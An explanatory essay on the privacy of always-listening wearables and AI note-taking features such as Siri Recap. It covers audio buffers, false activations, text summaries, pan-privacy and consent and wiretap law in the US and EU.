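Manufacturers' servers ran a second check, but for many wake words it also accepted about half of the false triggers. Even when Amazon's server rejected one, the Echo had already uploaded a second or two of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word, so the speaker must have been keeping a very short rolling buffer.

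Those devices are old, and their error rates may not apply to current ones, but accidental activation remains a problem. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) tested a filter for a commercial voice assistant on 3,667 interactions, of which 1,309 were unintentional. That proportion doesn't measure how often accidental activation happens in everyday use. At one setting, the filter caught 41% of the unintentional activations and wrongly blocked 6.5% of deliberate requests made in difficult conditions, even though the test included some of the filter's training examples.

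Replacing the wake word with a touch doesn't prevent unintended recording either. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people. Its microphone opened when the wearer touched the display or when the assistant asked a question. Of 3,030 different inputs that the assistant failed to understand, 71% were unintended, and many contained background speech. Failed inputs made up only 6 to 7% of all requests, so unintended inputs that the assistant failed to understand were probably about one request in twenty.

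A false save preserves more audio when the buffer is longer. At the highest rate Dubois and colleagues measured, 16 hours of constant dialogue would produce about 15 false saves. Those would preserve just under four minutes of audio with a 15-second buffer, or nearly four hours with a 15-minute buffer saved in full. Apple's double press should cause fewer accidental saves than a voice command, but the smartwatch results are a reason to measure this.

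### When "unsaved" footage survives

Wearers can also turn a buffer into an archive by habitually saving from it. Users of the Personal Audio Loop said they stopped writing down things that had been said aloud because they expected the device to have them. They rarely used it, but saving a line of text with one tap is easier than searching through audio, so people may save more often with newer products.

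The window may also grow. On the Georgia Tech phone, the window's length was a setting, and the hardware could hold 12 times the default. A company could lengthen such a window with a software update, and the device would look the same to everyone nearby.

With police body cameras, the gap between the advertised buffer and the available footage can be large. When an officer starts recording, many cameras also keep the moments just before. Yu (2019) reports in *The Details Beyond Body-Worn Camera Footage* that Axon cameras keep 30 seconds by default, usually without sound, and that police departments can extend this to two minutes.

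But a later Axon camera has a feature called Video Recall. According to a description quoted in a freedom of information request to London's Metropolitan Police, it gives access to buffered footage from the past 18 hours, 2,160 times as long as the 30-second default. The requester objected that this had very different privacy implications from the usual buffer. The force replied in 2025 that it had not enabled the feature on any of its cameras.

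Other forces have used similar features. Motorola Solutions' *V700 Body Camera* advertises that police can recover video of events "days after they happened", even if the officer never pressed record. It says that police in Des Moines used the technology in 2017 to retrieve video from when their camera system wasn't recording. The president of WatchGuard, which sold cameras with the same feature, told Police Magazine that most of its customers had it switched on. These accounts come from sellers, but sellers have every reason to describe accurately what their products can do.

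Consumer products can work this way too. Garmin's *Saving Unsaved Video Footage* (2024) explains how to browse a camera's temporary videos by day and time, then save clips from them. The owner can prevent this by choosing to delete unsaved video promptly.

These cases show that "unsaved" can mean "not yet overwritten" and that the size of the memory matters more than the name of the feature, but none shows that a 15-second audio buffer secretly keeps more. If the chip has room for only 15 seconds of sound and the software can't write the sound anywhere else, an update can't make the buffer hold 18 hours. An outside examiner could check both conditions, whereas a setting can be changed afterwards.

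### Capturing only on request

Some designers avoid the buffer altogether. *The Pen* (Tussa and Heredia, 2026) describes a pen-shaped device with a camera and microphone that people wear behind the ear for a single task. Pressing it takes a photograph, and pressing and holding it lets the wearer ask a question aloud. The wearer puts it away when the task is over.

If such a device works as described, W is zero. A thief would find no earlier conversations, only any photographs or questions that the system has stored. But the wearer must act before the useful moment, as with an ordinary recorder, so Maria couldn't use it to recover the surgeon's name after the waiter left.

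Tussa and Heredia tried the device with six people, who used it for 12 to 30 minutes while studying or working at a whiteboard. Participants felt more in control because they chose when to use it, and taking it off clearly ended the session. Putting it on marked the start less clearly, and one person felt the session began only with the first press. Some had to retake failed photographs, which interrupted their work.

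Participants were still uncomfortable using the device around others, because people might overhear them or object to the camera. Several minutes with six people can't show how the design would work in daily life, but the result suggests that a deliberate gesture doesn't remove the social awkwardness of a wearable camera. Participants were also interested in help they didn't have to ask for. A device that captures only on request can't offer much of that. It would have recorded nothing about Tom's operation unless Maria had pressed the button first.

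## The case for keeping text summaries and discarding the sound

Supporters of text summaries think an assistant can listen all day without keeping the audio, which they consider the most dangerous part of what it hears. To remind Maria about the birthday dinner, it needs only the date and the fact that she offered to book a table, so it doesn't have to keep Tom's voice, his pause before he mentioned the operation, or his exact words about the surgeon.

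Much of the risk comes from those extras. A voice can identify the speaker even if nobody says a name, and its tone can show that they are frightened, drunk or ill. Anyone with a recording can extract one sentence and play it to people who were never meant to hear it. If a summary leaks, Tom can at least say that the software got it wrong.

A summary is also far shorter. Forty minutes of nonstop talk in the café at 150 words a minute comes to 6,000 words and takes up about 77 MB as uncompressed sound. A five-line, 75-word summary takes up less than half a kilobyte and leaves out almost 99% of the words.

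### How Siri Recap turns speech into a summary

Siri Recap, one of the two conversation features for Apple's newest watches, follows this approach closely. Apple describes it on a support page and in an eleven-page paper, the *Audio Intelligence Privacy Overview* (September 2026). The wearer switches the feature on and can limit it to certain times or places, such as "only at work". It then works in eight steps:

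1. A small model on the watch checks for speech.
2. Sound enters a protected buffer in the watch's Secure Exclave, Apple's hardware-isolated processor.
3. The watch encrypts the sound and sends it to the Secure Exclave of the paired iPhone, over a dedicated channel that runs on top of Bluetooth.
4. The phone's Secure Exclave decrypts and transcribes the sound, and both devices delete it.
5. A language model on the phone condenses the transcript to less than half its length, keeping the topics but not the tone.
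6. The phone encrypts the condensed text and sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers.
7. A model on the server writes a title, a summary and key points, and returns them to the phone. According to Apple, the server keeps no copy.
8. The Siri app stores the result and syncs it between the wearer's devices. The wearer can edit, export or delete it, or have it deleted automatically within seven days.

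The phone also sends the server some context. *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, a forensics practitioner's review of the paper, lists calendar entries, any music playing and rough location labels such as "home" or "grocery store", but not GPS coordinates.

The server receives much more than the wearer reads. If the phone cuts the café conversation from 6,000 words to just under 3,000, it still uploads the equivalent of 20 minutes of talk, which the server reduces to Maria's 75-word summary. Apple could avoid the upload by generating the summary on the phone, but the AI models that run on its phones are small. In 2025 Apple described an on-device model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a separate model built for its servers.

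### What hardware isolation adds

On an ordinary phone, malicious software that takes over the operating system can usually read whatever the apps have in memory. Hardware isolation is meant to prevent that. Even Maria can't access the sound in the Secure Exclave, so nobody can trick her into handing it over.

This improves on an ordinary rolling buffer, which an intruder could secretly copy for as long as the break-in lasted. If the Secure Exclave works as Apple describes, the intruder would get no sound from the buffer. They could still read the summaries on an unlocked phone, or try to record through the microphone another way.

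Apple concludes that "no recording exists", and the blog post *New Apple Watches have ears* mocks the company for writing that audio "flows" into the buffer instead. As with Live Rewind, Apple's claim means that nobody can open an audio file, but the devices still held the words. Having no audio file protects Tom from a thief looking for his voice, but it doesn't help him if he objects to a machine taking notes on his operation.

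### What outsiders can check

When summaries sync through iCloud, only the wearer's devices have the encryption keys, so Apple's servers store text they cannot read. Private Cloud Compute, however, has to read the condensed transcript to summarise it, so privacy at that step depends on what the server software does with the text.

Apple lets independent experts inspect that software. A guide on soc.mil, a US military website, explains that Apple's devices connect only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Phones should therefore refuse to connect to a server that Apple secretly altered to save transcripts, and researchers could find the change if Apple logged the altered software. In the Scientific American article *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, says that consumers often can't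 inspect code themselves but that publishing it "at least facilitates external validation". The military guide still recommends turning Siri off as an extra precaution.

| Apple's claim | How an outsider could test it | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| No audio file exists | Extract all readable data from the watch and phone | What the Secure Exclave holds, and for how long |
| Sound travels to the phone encrypted | Capture the radio traffic | That only the paired phone has the key |
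| The servers keep nothing | Inspect the published software and the log | That the server hardware works as described |
| Deleting a summary removes it everywhere | Search each synced device afterwards | That no readable copy exists elsewhere |

The top row is the hardest to verify, because the barrier that protects the Secure Exclave from thieves also keeps examiners out. An examiner can show that no sound has leaked into the rest of the phone, but cannot watch the chip erase the sound. Apple's support page offers independent verification for Private Cloud Compute but not for the Secure Exclave. Apple also writes the software on both sides of the barrier and can change it in an update.

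### Is seven-day deletion the default?

Reports differ on what the wearer must do to keep a summary. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* and TechSpot reported in September that summaries disappear after seven days unless the wearer saves them. When the beta arrived in November, Six Colors reported that unused summaries disappear after seven days, which might mean that opening one is enough to keep it.

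Apple's support page is inconsistent about whether automatic deletion is a default or an option. One heading reads "Your data auto-deletes if you take no action", but the text beneath it states that summaries "can be set to" delete automatically after up to seven days. Rijo (2026), in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*, notes that the page is dated 3 November but still describes the features as coming later in the year, so its wording may be older than the software. Automatic deletion is probably on by default, with seven days as the longest setting, but Apple's wording doesn't establish this.

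The default matters because many people never change their settings. If Maria has ten conversations a day and unsaved summaries are deleted after seven days, she would have about 70 of them at any time. Without automatic deletion, she would have an archive of 3,650 after a year.

### Other products that discard the sound

Several smaller companies also promise to delete audio once they have transcribed it. TwinMind, a note-taking app, transcribes on the device by default and erases its temporary buffer every 30 seconds. It keeps a transcript without speaker names, and the user can replace that transcript with a summary. An optional backup sends encrypted transcripts to the cloud. TwinMind lists "better transcription models" among the benefits of this option, which may mean that audio leaves the device too.

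Earshot's *Privacy Policy* (2026) describes an iPhone app that listens only while the user has one of its live screens open. The app transcribes speech on the phone using Whisper Small, a speech recognition model from OpenAI. It never writes sound to disk, but it saves the transcripts on the phone and does not send them to the company.

MindVoice Meeting, an app for Macs, streams the sound to an outside speech-to-text company and afterwards stores only summaries and tasks, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2026). MindVoice promises that the audio is not "retained by us", but what the other company does with it depends on that company's own terms.

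| Product | Where transcription happens | Text that remains | What leaves the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri Recap | Phone's Secure Exclave | Summary | Condensed transcript, then the encrypted summary |
| TwinMind, default mode | The device | Transcript, or summary if the user prefers | Nothing, according to TwinMind |
| Earshot | Phone | Transcript | Nothing, according to Earshot |
| MindVoice Meeting | Outside company's servers | Summary and tasks | The sound itself |

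All four companies could truthfully advertise that they don't keep audio. Earshot protects Tom better against a breach at a company, because no company has his words, while MindVoice protects him better if someone picks up Maria's device a month later, because most of his words are gone by then. A buyer needs to ask who receives the sound before the product deletes it and how much of the wording remains.

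TwinMind also exaggerates when it calls its unlabelled transcripts "useless as legal evidence". A transcript without speakers' names is weaker evidence, but someone who was in the room can still say who said what.

### Can the device do everything itself?

On-device inference means running an AI model on the user's hardware instead of a company's servers. If a phone could transcribe, summarise and answer questions by itself, the wearer wouldn't need to trust Private Cloud Compute or similar services.

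*Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable* (Tussa, Heredia and Roy, 2025) describes a prototype that does this for single questions. The prototype, an earlier device related to the pen-shaped one in the previous section, weighs about 30 grams and has a camera, microphone and speaker. When the wearer says "hey dotty", it sends the spoken question, and a photograph if the question needs one, to a paired iPhone over Wi-Fi.

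The phone transcribes the question with Apple's offline speech recogniser. A small classifier then decides whether it is a command, a question about the photograph or ordinary conversation. Conversation goes to Llama 3.2 1B, a model whose billion parameters the team compressed to 4 bits each, or about half a gigabyte in total. A separate model, FastVLM, handles pictures. On an iPhone 14, a typical answer took two to three seconds, and no data left the phone.

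The battery was a bigger obstacle than the AI. Just listening for the wake word would drain it in about two hours. To last 24 hours, the device would have to draw no more than about 8 milliamps on average, and listening took 80 to 100. A larger battery would help but make the device heavier on the ear. Tussa and colleagues therefore designed the device for short sessions that the wearer starts.

The prototype can answer a question without a server, but that doesn't show whether a phone could summarise sixteen hours of talk every day. The device records only after its wake word, the phone runs the larger models only while the app is open on screen, and the tested version had no long-term memory of conversations. The evaluation was mostly internal and used one class of phone. Local processing still leaves data that could be stolen, because the app stores encrypted transcripts and embeddings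 on the phone.

### What a summary still gives away

Some people pose a greater risk to Tom with a summary than with a recording. Maria's flatmate probably wouldn't listen to forty minutes of café noise in the hope of hearing something interesting, but could quickly read a five-line summary. The flatmate could also search a year of summaries for Tom's name, or photograph the screen and send the picture to a friend.

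Leaving out speaker labels doesn't make Tom anonymous. Apple acknowledges that the summary may include names said aloud. Even if nobody says his name, a Thursday 3 p.m. entry about a back operation is easy to match with "coffee with Tom" in Maria's calendar. Siri Recap also filters certain sensitive details, but Apple warns that it may miss some.

Short text is also easy to copy. Apple lets wearers export summaries to Notes, Journal and other apps. Deleting the original summary removes it from the wearer's synced devices, but exported copies can remain.

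Overall, a summary is still no worse for privacy than a recording. Anyone who steals the recording can transcribe and summarise it within minutes, so they can do everything they could with the summary, and they also have Tom's voice. Discarding the sound helps most against thieves, courts and companies that would process a large collection with software, and least against a curious person with a few minutes and Maria's passcode.

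### Errors that nobody can check

Deleting the sound also removes the means of correcting the summary, as TechSpot pointed out. Suppose Tom sarcastically tells Maria, "Oh, I'm thrilled about the operation." Siri Recap removes signs of tone before the server writes anything, so the entry might read "Tom is looking forward to his operation". Maria would spot the mistake that evening, but by the spring she might believe the entry.

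Such mistakes do occur. Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026) reports that when a 404 Media reporter tested Siri Recap, his partner said the summary of her therapy session was inaccurate. Omissions can matter as much. Bergmann's *Siri Recap im Alltagstest* (2026) reports that a Bloomberg tester found the watch's notes on Apple's earnings call left out the new folding iPhone. If one summary in 50 contained a serious error, Maria would collect about 73 wrong entries a year from ten conversations a day, with nothing to mark them as wrong.

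Apple advises confirming important details with the people involved. That works for the date of a dinner, but not so well if Maria and Tom fall out over whether he promised to lend her the deposit for the flat, and the summary includes that promise. A recording might embarrass Tom, but it could also show that he never made the promise.

Supporters can fairly reply that handwritten notes have the same weakness, and Apple compares a recap to notes someone might jot down after a conversation. But people choose what goes in their notes and often remember writing them. Maria may never have read the entry about the deposit before the argument, and she may trust it more than her own memory because a machine with no stake in the matter wrote it.

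A product could keep the sound for one day so that the wearer can check the summaries against it. This would catch the mistakes that Maria looked for that evening, but it would also expose up to 16 hours of sound to a thief. Apple has chosen not to do this, and MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concluded after two weeks that the privacy safeguards limit how useful the feature is.

### Pan-privacy: a memory that reveals almost nothing

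A thief can still learn what people talked about from an accurate summary. In *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms* (2010), Dwork, Naor and colleagues studied programs that store far less. A pan-private program reads a stream of data and produces useful totals, but its memory at any moment reveals little about whether a particular person appeared in the stream.

To define this, take two streams that are identical except that Tom appears in only one of them. Let S be any set of things an intruder might observe, counting both the program's memory at the moment of the break-in and its published answers. The program is pan-private with parameter ε if, for every S,

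Pr(S with Tom) ≤ e^ε × Pr(S without Tom)

and the same holds with the two streams swapped. Here e is about 2.718. If ε is 0, the intruder learns nothing about Tom. If ε is 1, no observation can be more than 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other.

Suppose Maria wants to know how many of the 1,000 people in her address book she speaks to in a year. An ordinary program would tick off each name, and a thief could read the ticks. A pan-private counter works differently:

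1. It gives each person one bit, a 0 or a 1, chosen by a fair coin toss.
2. Each time Maria speaks to someone, it throws away that person's bit and draws a new one, which is 1 with probability 3/4.
3. At the end of the year, it counts the ones.

| | Tom's bit is 1 | Tom's bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Maria spoke to Tom | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Maria didn't speak to Tom | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The corresponding probabilities in the two rows differ by at most a factor of two, which is within the limit for ε = 1. If a thief initially put the chance that Maria had spoken to Tom at 50%, finding a 1 would raise it to 60% and finding a 0 would lower it to 33%. These probabilities are the same after ten conversations as after one, because each draw replaces the last.

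The program can still use the total number of ones to estimate how many people Maria spoke to. If she spoke to a share f of the people, the expected share of ones is θ = 1/2 + f/4, so the program estimates f as 4(θ − 1/2). If it finds 570 ones among 1,000 bits, then θ is 0.57 and f is 0.28, or 280 people. The coin tosses give this estimate a standard error of about 61 people, or 22%. With 100,000 bits and the same share of ones, the estimate would be 28,000 people with a standard error of about 610, or 2%.

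The guarantee holds only if an intruder sees the memory once. An intruder who looked just before and just after the café meeting might see that Tom's bit had changed, which would prove that Maria had spoken to him. Dwork and colleagues also add random noise to the published total, because someone who had copied the bits earlier could otherwise compare that copy with the total.

Large totals are useful to companies. Apple (2026) says in its privacy terms that it may collect aggregated trends about the content Apple Intelligence processes if users agree to share analytics. A pan-private counter could estimate how many wearers discuss medical appointments without keeping a reliable record of whether any particular wearer did.

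An assistant with a pan-private memory could not reliably tell her which restaurant Tom recommended, however it was designed. Suppose he might have named any of 100 restaurants, and ε = 1. For each restaurant, the chance of a correct answer is at most 2.7 times the chance that the assistant would have given the same answer if Tom had recommended nothing. The chances of those answers when he recommended nothing add up to at most 1, so the assistant's average accuracy across the 100 restaurants is at most 2.7%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

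The limit applies because, under the definition, the intruder can read everything the assistant can. Encryption avoids this limit because Maria has a key that the intruder lacks. Her assistant can remember the restaurant, but an intruder who steals the file can't read it. This protection fails if someone else has her passcode.

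## The case for requiring consent before anything is captured

Tom might object to Maria's pendant even if it deleted every word within a second. He chose to tell Maria about his operation, but nobody asked whether he agreed to be recorded. People who share this objection think that recording without consent is wrong in itself, and that deletion only limits the damage. They want the device to record nothing until everyone present has agreed.

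Not all of the best-known critics of wearable recorders would require consent before capture. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, writes that being visible in public "shouldn't mean it's suddenly okay to catalog and identify everyone". It complains that a bystander who notices a camera has to ask the stranger wearing it to stop, which can turn "awkward or confrontational". But EFF tells owners that they often have a right to record in public, and mainly asks them to respect the customs of the place.

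The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the US government in 2015 to investigate whether "always on" devices broke wiretapping law. In EPIC's *AI wearables want to remember everything*, its senior counsel Sara Geoghegan says the recording light on smart glasses is "small, and people might not notice it." Her complaint is about notice, but consent also requires a chance to refuse, which a bystander might not have even if the light were bright.

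Consumer Reports comes closer to the strict view. According to *SB 1130* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on wearable recorders, Consumer Reports told legislators that these devices erode "well-established norms of personal agency and informed consent". One of the organisation's examples is a woman who realised during a waxing appointment that the technician was wearing Meta glasses. The technician said they weren't recording, but the woman had no way to check.

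### Information and the setting it came from

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, set out the theory behind much of this criticism in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argued that privacy doesn't depend on secrecy. It depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Her theory describes a flow by five features:

| Feature | Tom tells Maria in the café | Maria's assistant is also on |
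|---|---|---|
| Subject | Tom | Tom |
| Sender | Tom | Tom, then the device |
| Recipient | Maria | Maria, the provider's servers and anyone who can open her account |
| Type of information | His health | His health |
| Terms of the flow | A friend's discretion and fading memory | Searchable text, kept for as long as the settings allow |

The recipients of the information and the terms on which it is shared have changed, and Tom may not know. Nissenbaum presumes that such a change is wrong unless the new flow serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one.

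The theory also explains why it isn't enough that Tom spoke in a public place. The committee's analysis quotes the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who writes that people in public rely on obscurity, expecting that others "won't be paying attention or watching or listening". Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026) gives the example of a gym that lets members film their own exercises if they keep other people out of the picture, but bans livestreaming, which shows the same room and people to a different audience.

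However, contextual integrity doesn't require consent for every flow. A family doctor who sends Tom's notes to his surgeon is following the norms of medicine even if nobody asks Tom again. Norms can change, and if most people came to expect watches to take notes, Maria's entry might no longer violate one. Nissenbaum answers that a common practice must still be justified by what it does for people.

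Her theory is therefore a strong argument against an undisclosed summary of Tom's operation. It is a weaker argument against a 15-second buffer that overwrites itself unread, because the information barely reaches a new recipient. A strict supporter of consent would reply that Tom still loses something, because Maria alone now decides whether his last sentence becomes text.

### Speaking less freely

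In *United States v. White* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed the use of an informer wearing a hidden transmitter. In dissent, Justice John Harlan wrote that "words would be measured a good deal more carefully" if people suspected that someone was transmitting and transcribing their conversations.

Harlan was concerned about the police, but the argument applies to friends too. It depends on what speakers suspect, so a short retention window does little to answer it. Tom can't see the settings on anyone's watch, so if one watch in ten is taking notes, he may be guarded with all ten wearers. Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, fears an age in which "there is no such thing as an ephemeral comment".

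The evidence for this effect is mostly indirect. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics after the revelations about US government surveillance in June 2013. That study looked at reading and fear of the government rather than conversation between friends. Cox reports that some people in the San Francisco Bay Area now assume someone is always recording them, but does not report that they say less as a result.

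Asking for consent can also inhibit people. Tom may become guarded as soon as Maria asks to record, whereas a recording he never suspects won't change what he says. A consent rule helps people speak freely only if they can trust that nobody is recording without asking.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

The third argument is about fairness. Suppose a note about the café conversation is worth $2 to Maria, and the risk of a leak has an average cost of 50 cents for her and $3 for Tom. Maria gains $1.50 by recording, so she has a reason to do it, even though she and Tom together lose $1.50. If she has to ask first, Tom can refuse, or agree on condition that she leaves out the operation.

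Deleting recordings sooner may reduce Tom's $3, but Maria still makes the decision for him. Apple offers bystanders some protection by leaving out speaker labels and designing Siri Recap to favour conversations in which the wearer takes part. Beyond that, it tells wearers to "be mindful of those around you", which leaves the choice with the person who benefits.

Tom sometimes benefits too, for example when Maria remembers to book his table. And a rule that everyone must agree lets one person block a recording even if the others would gain far more than that person would lose. The argument for requiring consent is most convincing when a bystander gets nothing in return, like someone sitting at the next table.

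### One-party and all-party consent

US federal law usually allows a conversation to be recorded if one person in it agrees. The Wiretap Act (18 U.S.C. § 2511) lets people record their own conversations unless they do so to commit a crime or a tort (a wrong for which they could be sued). Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Accessibility is not an excuse to forgo privacy* (2023) counted 35 states with a one-party consent rule. It notes that the wearer of a recording pendant in those states could legally record someone who "simply thinks the device is a necklace".

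At least 11 states require all-party consent, meaning that everyone in a conversation must agree to being recorded, according to Dellinger's *State AGs Have Some Questions About the Always-Listening Apple Watch* (2026). Counts of these states vary, partly because some states treat phone calls and face-to-face conversations differently.

Even a one-party rule doesn't cover everything a watch picks up. Maria can consent to the recording of her own conversation but not the couple's at the next table, because she isn't part of theirs. The couple still might not win a federal case, because the Act protects spoken words only if the speakers could reasonably expect that nobody was intercepting them, and it punishes only intentional interception. *Accidental Wiretaps*, by Barrett and Liccardi, examines how privacy law applies to accidental activations.

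California's all-party rule has a similar limit. Section 632 of its Penal Code protects "confidential" communications, which exclude those that people may reasonably expect to be overheard or recorded. Tom's quiet remarks in a corner might qualify, but an order shouted across the counter would not. Anyone recorded unlawfully can claim $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater, so ten such recordings could cost a wearer at least $50,000. But it may become easier to argue that Tom should have expected to be recorded as listening watches become more common.

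Even where the law requires only one participant's consent, how the provider uses the speech can matter. Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* describes a lawsuit against the transcription company Otter. The plaintiffs say that Otter committed a tort by using people's conversations to train its models, and that one participant's consent is therefore no defence.

### Does transcription without a recording count?

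Apple stresses that its watch creates no audio recording. Weinstein (2026), in *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio*, points out that all-party laws usually cover eavesdropping as well as recording, and that the word "legal" appears nowhere in Apple's privacy paper. The wording of the statutes supports his point:

| Law | Who must consent | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, 18 U.S.C. §§ 2510–2511 | One party | Acquiring the contents of speech with a device |
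| California, Penal Code § 632 | All parties | Using an amplifying or recording device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential conversation |
| Illinois, 720 ILCS 5/14-2 | All parties | Secretly transmitting or recording a private conversation |
| New Hampshire, RSA 570-A | All parties | Acquiring or recording the contents of speech with a device |
| Washington, RCW 9.73.030 | All parties | Intercepting or recording a private conversation with a device designed to record or transmit |

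None of these laws is limited to stored sound. The federal definition of "contents" includes the substance or meaning of what someone said, so it could cover a summary. Siri Recap also sends encrypted sound from the watch to the phone, which may count as transmitting it.

A wearer would have reasonable defences. Maria heard Tom's words lawfully, so notes on them arguably give her nothing new. A California court might also decide that a device that makes no recording isn't a "recording device". Judges applying a neighbouring section of California's code to websites and phone calls have disagreed about how to treat the companies that supply the software. Some treat the software as the customer's own tool, like a tape recorder, while others ask whether the supplier could use the data for itself. Apple's claim that it can't read the data would help it under the second test, and a provider that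 trains its models on transcripts would do worse.

Live Rewind may alert people too late for their consent to be valid. Epstein Becker Green's *Frances Green and Megan Archibald Co-Author Article in New York Law Journal* summarises *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, in which a court held that a visitor's consent was invalid because the website had already begun collecting data. Live Rewind's chime sounds after the 15 seconds of speech it displays. If courts applied the same reasoning to a watch, Tom's silence after the chime wouldn't count as permission. "No recording exists" is a better defence against a charge of recording than against one of interception, but the courts have yet to settle how either charge applies to a watch that transcribes speech and discards the sound.

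### State inquiries and new laws

Only one state attorney general's office had confirmed a review of Apple's features by 7 December 2026. The New Hampshire Department of Justice told Cox (2026, *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features*) that its Data Privacy Unit was "actively reviewing this matter" and had contacted Apple about the implications under state law. The department mentioned technology that "may capture or retain" people's speech without their consent, so its concern covers capture as well as storage. It declined to say more and announced no finding against Apple.

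The Illinois attorney general's office invited affected consumers to file complaints, and California's did not reply. Public Citizen, a consumer group, raised the features at a meeting of about 80 state lawmakers and staff. Apple did not respond to Dellinger about possible legal challenges.

California's Senate Bill 1130 came close to becoming law that autumn. It would have required explicit consent before anyone used a wearable to capture a person in a part of a business where that person reasonably expected privacy, such as a changing room. It would also have required a prominent recording signal on devices sold from 2028. Its definition of a wearable recorder included devices that can transmit what they receive to another device, so storing no sound would not by itself have exempted Apple.

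Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September (Austin, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*). He agreed that invasive uses "demand a legislative response" but objected that the definition might include smartwatches and other everyday devices (Sataua, 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*). Louisiana, by contrast, passed a law on smart glasses in 2026. With some exceptions, it requires users to tell the people they are talking to when they are recording or transcribing, but it does not require them to get permission.

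### European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how long a company may keep personal data as well as whether it may collect it. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e), a company may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so, as with data minimisation, much depends on how the company words its purpose.

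Consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under Article 6 of the GDPR. Health information, such as a mention of someone's operation, gets stronger protection under Article 9, which requires explicit consent or another narrow exception. Deleting the information quickly doesn't remove the need for a legal ground, because the GDPR counts collection as processing.

Maria may not have to follow these rules herself. Article 2(2)(c) exempts "purely personal or household" activity, which probably covers private notes about a friend. But Recital 18, part of the GDPR's introductory text, says that the Regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for such activity. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed a public footpath. A pendant that records strangers all over town might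 fall outside it for the same reason, although a wearable that takes notes differs from a fixed camera in many ways.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, applied the principle of storage limitation to voice assistants in its *Guidelines 02/2021*. The Board says that providers should not simply keep personal data until the user asks them to delete it, and that default settings should store as little as possible. It also says that a provider that finds a recording caused by a mistaken activation should delete it immediately. The Board wrote this for assistants that wait for a wake word. An assistant that listens all day would process far more speech from people who never chose to use it.

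National criminal law can be stricter. Section 201 of Germany's Criminal Code makes it an offence to record someone's private speech without permission, or to use a listening device on private speech not intended for the listener. As in the United States, having made no recording wouldn't be a defence to a charge of eavesdropping on people at the next table.

Apple says that Siri Recap and Live Rewind will not initially be available in the EU, and does not give a reason.

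### "People already take notes"

If Maria went home and wrote five lines about Tom in her diary, few people would say she had wronged him. Defenders of these devices ask why it should matter that a watch writes the lines for her. The main opinion in *United States v. White* used similar reasoning: because an informer could lawfully write down a conversation afterwards, there was no constitutional difference if he transmitted it.

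California's Supreme Court rejected that comparison in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a case about someone who secretly listened on an extension telephone. The court distinguished between a friend who later repeats a secret and an unannounced listener, human or mechanical, who hears it as it is told. Whenever Tom confides in Maria, he takes the risk that she will repeat what he says, and he can judge that risk from what he knows of her.

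The reply is fairly convincing for a short summary of the wearer's own conversation, which a good listener could have written. It is weak for verbatim text and weaker for overheard talk. When Cox tested Siri Recap in a café, it recorded personal details about strangers that he hadn't consciously heard and so couldn't have written in a diary.

### People who depend on capture

Some wearers need the help much more than Maria does. *Apple is listening* (2026), a blog post that otherwise raises concerns about bystanders, says such a watch could be liberating for people who forget entire meetings because of poor working memory. If every colleague could refuse consent, these people might lose their aid where they need it most.

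Lawmakers have usually dealt with this through exemptions. The federal Wiretap Act doesn't count an ordinary hearing aid as an intercepting device. The final version of California's bill went further and would also have exempted devices that help people with disabilities carry out daily activities (CalMatters, *SB 1130*, 2026).

This reply justifies an exception only for people who need one. It also shows that consent can't be an absolute requirement, because Tom's words are just as exposed when a disabled wearer captures them, yet most people would accept that risk because the wearer's need is greater. An exemption also reduces the wearer's own privacy, since they may have to reveal a disability to explain why the device is on.

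### The trouble with asking everyone

Asking Tom takes a few seconds, and he could agree once for all their future conversations. Getting consent from a group is harder. If each person independently had a 10% chance of refusing, five friends would all agree 59% of the time, but twenty people within earshot would all agree only 12% of the time. The rule would therefore, in practice, forbid recording in a busy café.

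Opponents of regulation see a consent requirement as a threat to the whole product category. *Out, damned spot!*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that precautionary rules could endanger wearable AI. Supporters of consent can reply that a product is flawed if it works only when nobody is allowed to object.

People may also not feel free to refuse. *Apple is listening* describes six friends at a pub table, one of them wearing the watch, and suggests that many people would lack the confidence to ask the wearer to turn it off. Treating silence as consent would therefore favour the wearer, so the wearer has to ask before recording starts, and refusing has to be easy.

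Better design can remove some of the difficulty of getting consent. Washington's law accepts a clear announcement to everyone in the conversation as consent, if any recording includes the announcement. A device could also ignore every voice except those of people who have agreed. The Limitless pendant had a "consent mode" for new voices, but it was off by default. In Santa Clara University's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*, internet ethicist Irina Raicu calls that default "a troubling signal about respect for privacy".

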